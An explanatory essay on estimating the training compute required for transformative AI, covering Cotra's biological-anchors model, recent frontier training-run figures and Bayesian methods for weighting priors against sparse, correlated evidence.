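# Priors and Sparse Evidence in Estimating the Compute Needed for Transformative AI

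## What is being estimated and why the evidence is thin

The compute requirement for transformative AI is the least computation needed to train an AI system that could change the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has measured it, because nobody has trained such a system. Forecasters estimate it anyway because it is one of the few things they can use to judge when such a system might arrive. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Her colleague Tom Davidson approached the timing question from different priors in 2021, the research group Epoch AI proposed its own method in 2023, and several people re-examined the whole exercise in 2025 and 2026. All of them had to combine a judgement formed before seeing the data with a small amount of indirect evidence.

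A language model holds a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training consists mostly of adjusting them repeatedly so that the model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. Each adjustment takes a few additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP over the whole run. (FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations that a chip, or on some estimates a brain, performs in a second.) Training compute is usually written in shorthand, with 1e23 meaning a 1 followed by 23 zeros. Differences are usually given in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so 1e26 is three OOM more than 1e23.

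### How large the largest runs have been

OpenAI published the training compute for GPT-3, but for most later models only outside estimates exist. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives a series of figures for OpenAI's models that ends with GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship of September 2026. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh repeats the first and last of these figures in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (2026) and credits them to a New York Times feature of 15 October 2026, so the two sources should count as one estimate. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run.

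| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Base-10 logarithm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8e19 | 19.3 | Internazionale |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 5e21 | 21.7 | Internazionale |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 3e23 | 23.5 | OpenAI |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6e24 | 24.4 | Internazionale |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | 25.3 | Internazionale |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5e26 | 26.7 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | just under 1e27 | just under 27 | Internazionale |

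The Astra figure deserves some suspicion, since OpenAI has not confirmed it. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run used about 100,000 graphics processors for 90 to 120 days, or roughly 1e12 processor-seconds. To reach 1e27 FLOP, each processor would have had to sustain about 1e15 operations a second, which is within reach of current Nvidia hardware. The two reports are therefore compatible, though both may rest on the same guesswork.

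If the figure is about right, frontier training compute has recently grown more slowly than its long-run trend. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of roughly 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. From GPT-4 to Astra, it grew by a factor of a little under 50 in three and a half years, or about 3 a year. There may be a larger run that nobody outside the company has estimated.

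### What would count as transformative, and with whose algorithms

Cotra's marker for transformative AI (TAI) is growth of the world economy at roughly ten times its usual rate. To make this tractable, she narrowed it to a "transformative model", a single trained model that would have an effect on that scale if many copies of it were run. Other forecasters estimate slightly different things. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological advance. Davidson's later Open Philanthropy report on the speed of AI takeoff extends Cotra's framework to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks.

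The different targets mostly lead to similar numbers. Epoch AI's 2022 visual summary of Cotra's draft includes the suspicion that she would have used the same biological starting points under somewhat different definitions of TAI. The estimates are too coarse for the definition to matter much, which is a sign of how little evidence constrains them.

The choice of which year's algorithms to assume matters much more. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, so the compute needed for TAI depends on which methods the developers would use. Cotra chose the methods of 2020. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy explains that this means the amount of compute with which experts in 2020, given a few years to experiment, could have trained the system. Fixing the year lets a single distribution describe a single unknown, and improvements after 2020 can be estimated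 separately, from their own evidence.

The drawback of defining the requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms is that it becomes a counterfactual, since nobody is going to spend 1e32 FLOP on those algorithms. Suppose a laboratory trains a transformative system in some later year with 1e29 FLOP. To recover the 2020 requirement, a forecaster would have to multiply that figure by the algorithmic gain since 2020, which is itself an estimate, so even then the requirement would be known only approximately.

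### The three parts of the model

Most of the models have the same skeleton. Write *R* for the requirement with 2020 algorithms, *C(y)* for the physical compute that some developer could afford for one training run in year *y*, and *A(y)* for the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020. The product *C(y)* × *A(y)* is the effective compute of year *y*: what the run is worth in 2020 terms. If algorithms have become 100 times more efficient, a run of 1e27 FLOP counts as 1e29. TAI becomes feasible in the model in the first year in which

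*C(y)* × *A(y)* ≥ *R*.

Since *R* is uncertain, the output for each year is a probability, equal to the share of the distribution over *R* at or below that year's effective compute.

In 2021, Karnofsky estimated that it would cost around a million trillion dollars to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where each attempt takes days, weeks or months of thinking. He also thought that spending on one model might eventually reach a trillion dollars or more. On these round numbers, cheaper chips and better algorithms would together have to cut the cost a million-fold, or six orders of magnitude, before a trillion dollars could pay for the training.

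Affordable compute is the easiest of the three parts to estimate because there are trends to plot. It depends on the price of computation and the willingness to pay for it. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that the price would halve about every two and a half years and that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP for a training run. Infobae puts the operating cost of the Astra run at $500 million to $1 billion, and 1% of US GDP is over $300 billion, so spending alone could in principle add another two and a half orders of magnitude of compute.

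The wider build-out of AI computing gives some idea of whether training compute will keep growing. Luke Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total computing capacity from AI chips has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that five large technology companies spent the equivalent of 2.3% of US GDP on capital investment over the first nine months of 2026, though this pays for far more than training. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

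These growth rates determine how far an error in *R* shifts the estimated date. At 5 times a year, physical compute takes about 17 months to grow by one OOM. At the rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, it takes about three years and eight months. Within just one family of hypotheses, her median for *R* ranges from about 1e31 to about 1e38, depending on the effective horizon length, which is how much experience a system needs on average to get one useful training signal. She called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Without algorithmic progress, covering those seven OOM would take ten years at the faster rate and about 26 at the slower one.

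Strictly, the model estimates when enough compute will be available, and Cotra used that date, with some caution, as an estimate of when TAI will arrive. She thought the model too aggressive in the near term, when regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could delay TAI, and too conservative in the long term, by which time researchers would probably have found other ways to build it. Her median was about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, but that the report got much else right. An implausible date doesn't by itself show that the compute requirement was wrong, since the error may be in either of the other two parts of the model.

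### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule combines judgement with data. The prior is the probability distribution a forecaster holds over an unknown quantity before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be under each possible value of the quantity. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

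Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the Astra run a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that 1e27 FLOP is enough for TAI with the algorithms of 2026, and a 70% chance that it takes more. The run finishes and the economy carries on as before. This outcome was certain if more compute was needed, but suppose it also had a 20% chance if 1e27 was enough, because OpenAI might have trained on the wrong data or the effects might take time to appear. Multiplying each prior by the chance of the outcome gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.70. Dividing 0.06 by the total of 0.76 shows that the probability that 1e27 is enough has fallen from 30% to about 8%.

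The other 92% has gone to higher values, but the evidence doesn't help divide it among them. The outcome was certain whether the requirement was 1e28 or 1e38, so the odds between those two are the same as in the prior.

Forecasters draw these distributions over the logarithm of FLOP, so that each OOM takes up the same width. The choice of scale affects the probabilities. Suppose one knows only that the requirement lies between 1e24 and 1e40 FLOP. Spreading the probability evenly over the plain number of FLOP puts 90% of it above 1e39 and about one chance in ten billion below 1e30, which nobody believes. A log-uniform distribution, which spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm, gives each of the sixteen OOM 6.25%. The logarithm also suits these estimates because they are products of several uncertain factors, such as brain size and amount of training data, and errors that multiply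 on the ordinary scale add on the logarithmic one.

### Why so little evidence bears on it

One transformative system with known training compute would set an upper bound on the requirement, subject to a correction for algorithms. Without one, training runs can only set lower bounds, and these are largely redundant. If 1e27 FLOP with the algorithms of 2026 fell short, we learn little from the fact that 2.1e25 FLOP with those of 2023 did too. Not everyone agrees that no such system exists yet. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, holds that AGI has already arrived, Infobae reports. By Cotra's marker it has not, since world growth is nowhere near ten times its usual rate.

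The runs are also few and similar to each other. Epoch AI's study of how long training takes used 38 language models, all released after 2020, among the five largest when published, and with an estimated training time. Most such models come from a handful of companies that use variants of one architecture, the transformer, and train on much the same internet text. If that design has a limitation that more compute cannot fix, it would probably show up in nearly all of them, so 38 models provide much less evidence than 38 independent trials would.

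Researchers also cannot directly measure what they want to know. They can estimate how much computation a brain performs, or record how well a model predicts text, how it scores on a test and how long a task it can finish. Inferring an effect on economic growth from any of these requires a further assumption, usually one without data of its own. Compute is also a proxy for everything else that goes into a system. Epoch AI defends using it because it is easy to measure, and because many deep learning methods were decades old before researchers had enough compute to make them work. Both are fair points, but the estimates may still be too optimistic because, as Karnofsky notes, even a developer with unlimited compute might find it prohibitively difficult to set up training so that the model gets enough attempts at the tasks that matter. Or they may be too pessimistic, since many specialised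 systems might together automate science without any single enormous training run.

Secrecy limits even the indirect evidence. Epoch AI's projections of how many models will exceed a given size rest only on publicly announced models whose training compute it can estimate. Where developers disclosed too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI has inferred some language models' training compute from their benchmark scores. These inferred figures are reasonable for guessing which models exceed a certain size, but they can't show how performance depends on compute because they already assume a relationship between the two. A forecaster who takes compute figures from a database therefore needs to know which ones were inferred this way.

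The wider forecasting community has not filled the gap either. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, about the future, and the organisers used some of the answers as inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the superforecasters differed substantially from Cotra on hardware costs, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency. But the tournament produced no forecasts of the 2020 compute requirement, so the organisers used Cotra's own distribution.

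## How much weight a prior should get against thin data

Anyone who already has a distribution over the compute requirement, whether Cotra's or their own, has to decide how far to move it when a new study appears. Bayes' rule gives the answer once they state how uncertain they were beforehand and how large the study's error might be. If the prior and the study's error are both normally distributed in the base-10 logarithm of FLOP, the updated mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the study's estimate. The calculation is easy, and most of the disagreement is about its inputs.

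### The weighting rule

Let *x* be the logarithm of the requirement. The forecaster's prior for *x* is normal with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. A study then reports a value *y*, which differs from *x* by a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation *e*. Leaving out constants, the prior probability of a given *x* is exp(−(*x* − *m*)²/2*s*²), and the likelihood of the reading is exp(−(*y* − *x*)²/2*e*²). Multiplying the two adds the exponents. Each exponent is a quadratic in *x*, so their sum is too, which means that the posterior is also normal. Completing the square gives

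posterior mean = *m* + *w*(*y* − *m*), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

posterior variance = *s*²*e*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

The measurement gets weight *w*, the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. The prior gets the remaining 1 − *w*.

In an invented example, a forecaster's prior is centred on 10^33 FLOP with a standard deviation of 4 orders of magnitude (OOM), and a study's estimate is 10^31. If the study's error has a standard deviation of 3 OOM, its weight is 16/(16 + 9) = 0.64. The centre therefore moves 64% of the way towards the study's estimate, giving a posterior of 10^31.7 FLOP, plus or minus 2.4 OOM. If the error is 8 OOM, the weight is only 16/(16 + 64) = 0.2, and the forecaster learns very little, since the posterior is 10^32.6 FLOP, plus or minus 3.6 OOM.

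Since the rule uses the squares of the two uncertainties, the weight changes quickly when they are nearly equal. A measurement gets nine tenths of the weight if its error is a third of the prior's standard deviation, and one tenth if its error is three times the standard deviation. For a prior with a standard deviation of 4 OOM, those errors are about 1.3 and 12 OOM.

The centre of each distribution is a median number of FLOP, which is far below the average. Under the posterior of 31.7 plus or minus 2.4, the gap is more than six OOM, because a small chance of enormous values dominates the average. A study that is unbiased on the logarithmic scale can therefore be badly biased in plain FLOP.

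### Shrinking a noisy estimate

Holden Karnofsky applied this rule to charity in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He argued that donors should shrink a rough estimate of a charity's cost-effectiveness towards what they would have expected without it, and shrink it more the rougher it was. Some donors instead took such estimates at face value, on the grounds that they were as likely to be too low as too high. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the algebra for Karnofsky.

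Karnofsky's simplest illustration is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. The site averaged each beer's reviews with ten imaginary ones at the overall mean score of 3.66 out of 5. A single five-star review would raise a beer's score only to about 3.8, while a hundred would raise it to about 4.9. The site gave no formal reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings had changed dramatically when it moved to a weaker prior. Compute estimates have no equivalent of a review count, so the forecaster has to judge both widths.

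Under this rule, a claim can lose influence by becoming more extreme. Karnofsky takes a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of *X* with an error that is also *X*. The posterior mean is *X*/(*X*² + 1), which falls as *X* rises above 1. With the compute prior of 33 plus or minus 4, a study's estimate of 29 with an error of 4 moves the centre by two OOM, while an estimate of 23 with an error of 10 moves it by only 1.4.

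Karnofsky also objected to two common shortcuts. The first is to call the prior very weak and then take the estimate more or less literally, even though a wide prior still matters when the estimate is also wide. The second is to multiply the estimate by a cautious-looking figure such as 10% without checking that the size of the discount fits the quality of the evidence.

*The prior can generally only be understood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) discusses a published survey of about 3,000 people, in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Under a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally probable, there is a 99.2% chance that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. But the proportion of girls at birth is very stable, and the known differences between groups are around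 half a percentage point or less. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a point reduces the best estimate from 8 points to 0.2, and one with a standard deviation of a tenth of a point reduces it to 0.007.

The survey would have been large enough to study a true difference of five points or more. Whether a prior is weak therefore depends on the measurement it is combined with. A prior with a standard deviation of 4 OOM gets 80% of the weight when combined with a study that has a standard error of 8 OOM, even though the forecaster would not be surprised to be wrong by a factor of ten thousand.

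The sex-ratio example makes an unusually good case for strong priors, though, because its prior is based on records of millions of births. Nobody has comparable records of transformative technologies and the computation they took. The example justifies a strong prior when background knowledge is strong, but it doesn't show how wide the prior should be when that knowledge is missing.

That choice can matter a great deal. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, David Barry took a round figure of $100 to save a life through one kind of health programme, assumed it was among the best 5%, and asked what a typical charity would then cost per life saved. The answer is about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude of cost-effectiveness, and about $260 if they span one. Two people could therefore agree on the $100 figure and its rank but still hold very different priors.

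### Errors that a study leaves out

A study's stated error usually reflects the noise in what it measured. A forecaster needs the error in *y* as a measurement of the compute requirement, and that error is nearly always larger.

Proxy mismatch is the gap between what a study measured and what the forecaster wants to know. Even if neuroscientists knew the brain's computing speed to within a factor of ten, the forecaster would still have to convert that speed into a training requirement. In that conversion, the choice of effective horizon length alone can move Cotra's median by seven OOM. If the mismatch is independent of the stated error, the variances add. In the invented example, a stated error of 3 and a mismatch of 4 give a total error of √(9 + 16) = 5, which cuts the study's weight from 0.64 to 0.39.

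Selection biases an estimate as well as making it less certain. Suppose five teams estimate the same quantity, each with an independent error of 3 OOM, and the forecaster hears only about the lowest result because it is the most newsworthy. On average, that result will be about 3.5 OOM too low, even if no team made a mistake. A related problem, the optimizer's curse, arises when people choose the option with the highest estimate, since that estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. The blog Coverage Critic (2019) discusses Karnofsky's approach as a proposed solution, although Karnofsky's post doesn't directly mention the curse.

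Shrinking the reading reduces the error that selection causes. If the other results are hidden, however, the forecaster also has to estimate the bias and subtract it before applying the weight. Suppose they think selection has lowered the reading of 31 by about 1 OOM, give or take 1. They should then use 32 as the reading and √(9 + 16 + 1) = 5.1 as the error. This centres the posterior on 32.6, as it was when the study's error was 8.

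Shared error limits how much a forecaster can gain from having several studies. Suppose five studies each give a reading with an error of 3, and so an error variance of 9. If the correlation between the errors is 0.8, then 7.2 of this variance is common to all five readings and 1.8 is separate. Averaging divides the separate part by five, to 0.36, and leaves the common part unchanged. The average therefore has an error of √(7.2 + 0.36) = 2.75, compared with √(9/5) = 1.34 if the readings were independent. In general, the average of *n* readings with equal error *e* and correlation *ρ* has a variance of *e*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*, which never falls below *e*²*ρ*. In this example, the average of a million readings would have an error of about 2.7.

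The table applies all of this to the invented prior of 33 plus or minus 4.

| Evidence | Reading used | Total error | Weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One study, error 3 | 31 | 3 | 0.64 | 31.7 ± 2.4 |
| One study, error 8 | 31 | 8 | 0.20 | 32.6 ± 3.6 |
| Error 3, proxy mismatch 4 | 31 | 5 | 0.39 | 32.2 ± 3.1 |
| The same, corrected for selection | 32 | 5.1 | 0.38 | 32.6 ± 3.1 |
| Five independent studies, error 3 each | 31 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 31.2 ± 1.3 |
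| Five studies, error 3 each, correlation 0.8 | 31 | 2.75 | 0.68 | 31.6 ± 2.3 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Five studies with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent studies, and no number of them is worth more than 1.25.

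Experts' forecasts are often strongly correlated, so a correlation of 0.8 may be a less extreme assumption than it sounds. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, cites research that found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. If all the managers were equally accurate and their errors were also correlated at 0.6, an unlimited number of them would provide less information than two independent forecasters of the same accuracy.

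Compute estimates can easily share errors. The forecasting tournament's results reuse Cotra's distribution over the requirement, so they aren't independent evidence about it. Several estimates might also start from the same figure for the brain's computing speed, or assume that the same kind of training will work. A forecaster can guess how correlated the estimates are by looking for assumptions that, if false, would move all of them in the same direction. Karnofsky put much more weight on conclusions supported by several lines of analysis that were as unrelated as possible.

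### When the prior and the data conflict

Under the weighting rule, the posterior's width doesn't depend on *y*. For a given study error, the forecaster ends up equally confident whether the study matches the prior exactly or contradicts it by twenty orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to check whether the study and the prior conflict before using the formula.

Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, distinguish two ways such an analysis can fail. The model of how the data arise may be wrong, so that the data would be surprising whatever the true value was. Or the model may be sound but the prior may put nearly all its probability on values the data don't support, which is a prior-data conflict. They would check the model first, since looking for a prior-data conflict makes no sense if the model is wrong.

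For a normal prior and a normal measurement, their test divides the gap between the measurement and the prior mean by √(*s*² + *e*²). In the original example, this is 2/5 = 0.4, and a gap at least that large would occur about 69% of the time. To reach the conventional 5% threshold, the gap would have to be 9.8 OOM, so the study's estimate would have to be below about 1e23 FLOP, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, or above about 1e43. With an error of 8 OOM, the gap would have to be over 17 OOM.

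This test will therefore almost never find a conflict when the prior is wide and the measurements are noisy. Evans and Moshonov point out that as the prior becomes infinitely wide, the test stops finding conflict altogether. A forecaster's prior may therefore pass only because it is too vague to conflict with the data.

Suppose instead that both estimates are more precise. The prior is 33 plus or minus 2, and a study gives 23 plus or minus 2. If both were sound, a gap this large would occur about four times in ten thousand. The weighting rule averages them to 28 plus or minus 1.4, which is hard to believe, since 28 is two and a half standard deviations from both centres. It makes more sense to suspect that either the prior or the study is badly wrong.

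A normal distribution leaves little room for that suspicion because its thin tails give extremely low probabilities to values far from the centre. Suppose the forecaster allows a 10% chance that the study went badly wrong, in which case its error is 10. A reading of 23 is much more probable if the study went wrong than if it went well, so Bayes' rule raises the 10% to about 91%. The posterior mean goes back up to 32.2, close to the prior.

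The forecaster could instead make the same allowance for the prior, with a 10% chance that its standard deviation should have been 10. By symmetry, the posterior mean is then 23.8. With both allowances, the posterior has two humps, one near 32.6 and the other near 23.4, each with about 45% of the probability. Its mean is 28, but reporting only the mean would hide the disagreement between the prior and the data.

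When the prior and the data are far apart, the posterior stays closer to the one with the lighter tail. The forecaster can't settle from the data which tail should be heavier, because the choice expresses how likely they think each source is to be badly wrong. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord objected that the right prior isn't always normal or log-normal, and Karnofsky replied that most of his arguments didn't depend on it. Karnofsky is right about ordinary noisy estimates that land fairly near the prior, but the shape of the tails matters a great deal for the extreme claims his post also discussed.

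Making every tail heavy just to be safe would be a mistake because, as Gelman and colleagues warn, a model with too many heavy-tailed parts can put too much probability on absurd values. Their rule of thumb is that the heavier the tail on one part, the less ambitious the modeller can be with the rest.

Evans and Moshonov think it is hard to justify changing the prior just to remove a conflict with the data. The best response is to collect more data, since enough data will overwhelm the prior. Otherwise, an analyst can rerun the calculation with a noninformative prior and ignore the conflict if the conclusions don't differ enough to matter in practice. For compute forecasts, one order of magnitude might be a reasonable threshold, since it corresponds to about 17 months of growth at the recent rate.

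This advice is harder to follow with thin evidence. With only one reading, the forecaster can't check the measurement model separately, because some value of the compute requirement would always make the reading unsurprising. If the reading conflicts with the prior, either the prior or the measurement model could be wrong. In a forecast assembled from several parts, the conflict has even more possible sources. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* notes that priors, the assumed form of the likelihood and other model assumptions can each conflict with the data or with one another. In *Using Prior Expansions for Prior-Data Conflict Checking*, Nott, Seah and colleagues (2021) embed the prior in a larger family of priors, and different choices of family can help show the kind of conflict. For instance, a forecaster could try a family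 with heavier tails.

### The case against leaning on priors

All of this assumes that the prior deserves its weight, but it may be little more than the first number the forecaster heard. Cotra's estimates have been public since 2020, and someone who read them before thinking about the question may have anchored on them. If they then update on her report, they will count the same evidence twice.

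Double counting can also happen when a study's author has already adjusted the result, as Cotra did when she used her own judgement to adjust a study's finding on algorithmic progress. Suppose the raw reading in the first example was 31, but the author shrank it toward the prior, to 31.7, before publishing. A forecaster who mistakes 31.7 for the raw reading and shrinks it again will get 32.2. Critics of Karnofsky made a similar complaint about his adjustment. In his response to *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, he denied thinking that priors could rule out a sufficiently high estimate, and agreed that a vast possible benefit doesn't by itself disqualify an opportunity.

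A further problem is that people can usually choose among several reference classes, the sets of past cases from which they derive priors, so someone who wants a particular answer can look for a class that provides it. Karnofsky admits that the prior for a deworming charity might come from other deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending, and he knew of no figures for any of them.

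The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo criticized a looser version of this practice in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). Taking the outside view originally meant ignoring the details of a case and looking at how often similar cases, called a reference class, had turned out a certain way. He found people using the term for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing ideas that sounded weird. He roughly estimated that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He thought the other methods were getting undeserved credit from studies that had found reference classes improve forecasts. He listed Cotra's model among the things people call the outside view and also among the things they call the inside view.

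Kokotajlo opens the post with a remark from someone who thought that people trying to understand an AGI takeoff must use the outside view, since nobody has seen one. He thinks this is backwards, because an outside view would be much more useful if there had been many takeoffs to learn from. I think his claim is too strong as a general rule, but it does apply to the compute requirement.

Transformative AI has no past cases to count, so any reference class for it has to come from other kinds of technology, and the resulting prior depends heavily on how similar the forecaster judges those technologies to be.

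Kokotajlo does not object to reference classes themselves, and cites Davidson's as an example that comes with a dataset. He wants people to name the method they are using and, if they appeal to a prior, to say whether it comes from intuition, a reference class or a model. One later reviewer of the post found a permanent ban on the term "outside view" too absolute, since people misuse plenty of useful words, and said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their own predictions. Another still found it helpful to distinguish between reasoning based on patterns and reasoning based on mechanisms, without assuming that either was better. Kokotajlo called the more moderate position sensible but stood by his own, and thought the disagreement depended on how the ban worked in real conversations.

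Karnofsky responds to the problem of choosing a reference class by relying on intuition, which can draw on many classes at once, and by openly presenting it as intuition. He concedes that this can become an excuse for believing what one wants. Other people also can't check an intuition the way they can check a dataset, so his approach works better for private decisions than for published forecasts.

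Dropping the prior wouldn't solve these problems, because that amounts to using a flat prior, which is also a choice and can give very bad estimates, as the sex-ratio case shows. A forecaster can test how much the prior matters. If its centre is wrong by 3 OOM, the posterior in the first example will be wrong by about 1.1 OOM when the study's error is 3 OOM, and by 2.4 OOM when the study's error is 8 OOM. Gelman and colleagues also suggest asking whether a prior could generate the kind of data one expects to see. The prior of 33 plus or minus 4 gives a probability of about 7% to requirements below 1e27 FLOP. Anyone who finds that figure far too high or far too low should change the prior before looking at the study.

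### When the prior should dominate and when it should yield

The prior should get most of the weight if its standard deviation is smaller than the total error in the data and it rests on evidence the study didn't use. If such a prior has a standard deviation of 4 orders of magnitude (OOM), it should outweigh any single study whose error exceeds 4 OOM, including error from proxy mismatch and selection. It should also outweigh any number of studies whose shared error exceeds 4 OOM, because more studies of the same kind can't reduce that error.

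The data should get more weight than the prior if their total error is smaller than the prior's standard deviation, and almost all the weight if the error is less than a third as large. When evidence is thin, reaching that level of accuracy usually takes several readings that agree and that would fail for different reasons. If an observation rules out a value, the forecaster should assign that value zero probability, however confident they were in it before.

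A forecaster should also widen a prior if they can't say where it came from, or if an equally defensible reference class would move its centre by more than its standard deviation. Widening the prior gives the data more weight. If the prior and the reading differ by more than about twice √(*s*² + *e*²), the forecaster should check both for mistakes and, if they find none, publish a distribution with two peaks.

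## Priors built from brains, lifetimes and evolution

Cotra's distribution over the compute requirement combines six hypotheses about how the requirement relates to biology. Each hypothesis has its own distribution, which she weighted by how plausible she found the hypothesis. Her estimate is easy to examine because she wrote down each step and said which ones were guesses.

| Hypothesis | Starting point | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
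|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with an effective horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network as fast as the brain-sized one, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with an effective horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
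| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with an effective horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | | Above the evolution hypothesis | 10% |

The lifetime hypothesis had a median of 1e27 FLOP before Cotra removed values that existing training runs seemed to rule out. She thought hardest about the three horizon hypotheses, which together carry 65% of the weight. All three describe an ordinary neural network about as powerful as a human brain, and they differ only in how much experience the network needs for each useful piece of feedback.

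### The formula for a brain-sized network

For these networks, Cotra calculated the requirement as

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*.

*F* is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Epoch AI explains that a language model processes three or four words of text in that time. *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, so *F* × *H* is the number of FLOP needed for one useful training signal. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* × *P*^*α* is the number of signals needed to train them.

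Cotra based *F* on the human brain. The brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires between 0.1 and 2 times a second. That makes 1e13 to 2e15 firings a second, and her central estimate for the brain was 1e15 FLOP/s. She multiplied this by ten because the network designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain, which gave 1e16 FLOP/s.

Cotra derived *P* from *F*. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she thought a transformative model would need to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. This is roughly human speed, since people speak about two and a half words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and therefore 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. She chose about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which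 gives 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

The values of *K* and *α* come from theory and from experiments on much smaller networks. With *K* at 1,700 and *α* at 0.8, a network with 3e14 parameters needs 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8, or about 6.5e14, training signals, just over two per parameter. This is a long extrapolation, but the result is not very sensitive to the exponent. If *α* is off by 0.1, and *K* is adjusted so that the curve still fits networks with a billion parameters, the estimate for 3e14 parameters changes by a little over half an OOM.

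An error in *F* has a larger effect because *P* rises in proportion to *F*. One extra OOM in the model's speed therefore adds 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 OOM to the training requirement.

These central values multiply to 2e32 FLOP at a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of the short range. Cotra's median is 1e31, and Epoch AI's summary of her draft gives 1e32. The gap may arise because she multiplied whole distributions, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians if the distributions are skewed or correlated. At a horizon of one year, the central values give 2e38 FLOP, which is closer to her median of 1e38.

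### Effective horizon length

A training signal is useful, in Cotra's sense, if it shows whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. The effective horizon for predicting the next word might be about a second, because the next word immediately shows how good the prediction was. Epoch AI suggests that the horizon for true-or-false questions about a sentence might be the length of the sentence. A decision whether to sell a company could take years to evaluate.

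Cotra feared that the horizon would be long because she thought a single model could transform the economy only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as people do. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, is far less efficient. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas human professionals train for a few years. GPT-3 went through about 3,000 subjective years of reading.

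She doubted that researchers could design an algorithm by hand that would close this gap. They would more likely have to use meta-learning, in which gradient descent searches for a model that learns in its own, better way. Evolution presumably selected animals for learning ability in much the same way, and a generation lasted months or years. It might take about as long to tell which of two similar models learns better.

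But she also listed many ways around the problem. Human overseers can reward behaviour they expect to bring benefits later, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. A long chain of reasoning can consist of short steps that a model learns separately. Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. The long-term part of a task may also matter less than it seems to. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty. This was largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

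A real training run would mix short and long signals, so *H* is an average, and a few very long episodes can dominate it. If 1% of the training data has to come in year-long episodes, the average is at least 3.65 days, no matter how short the rest are.

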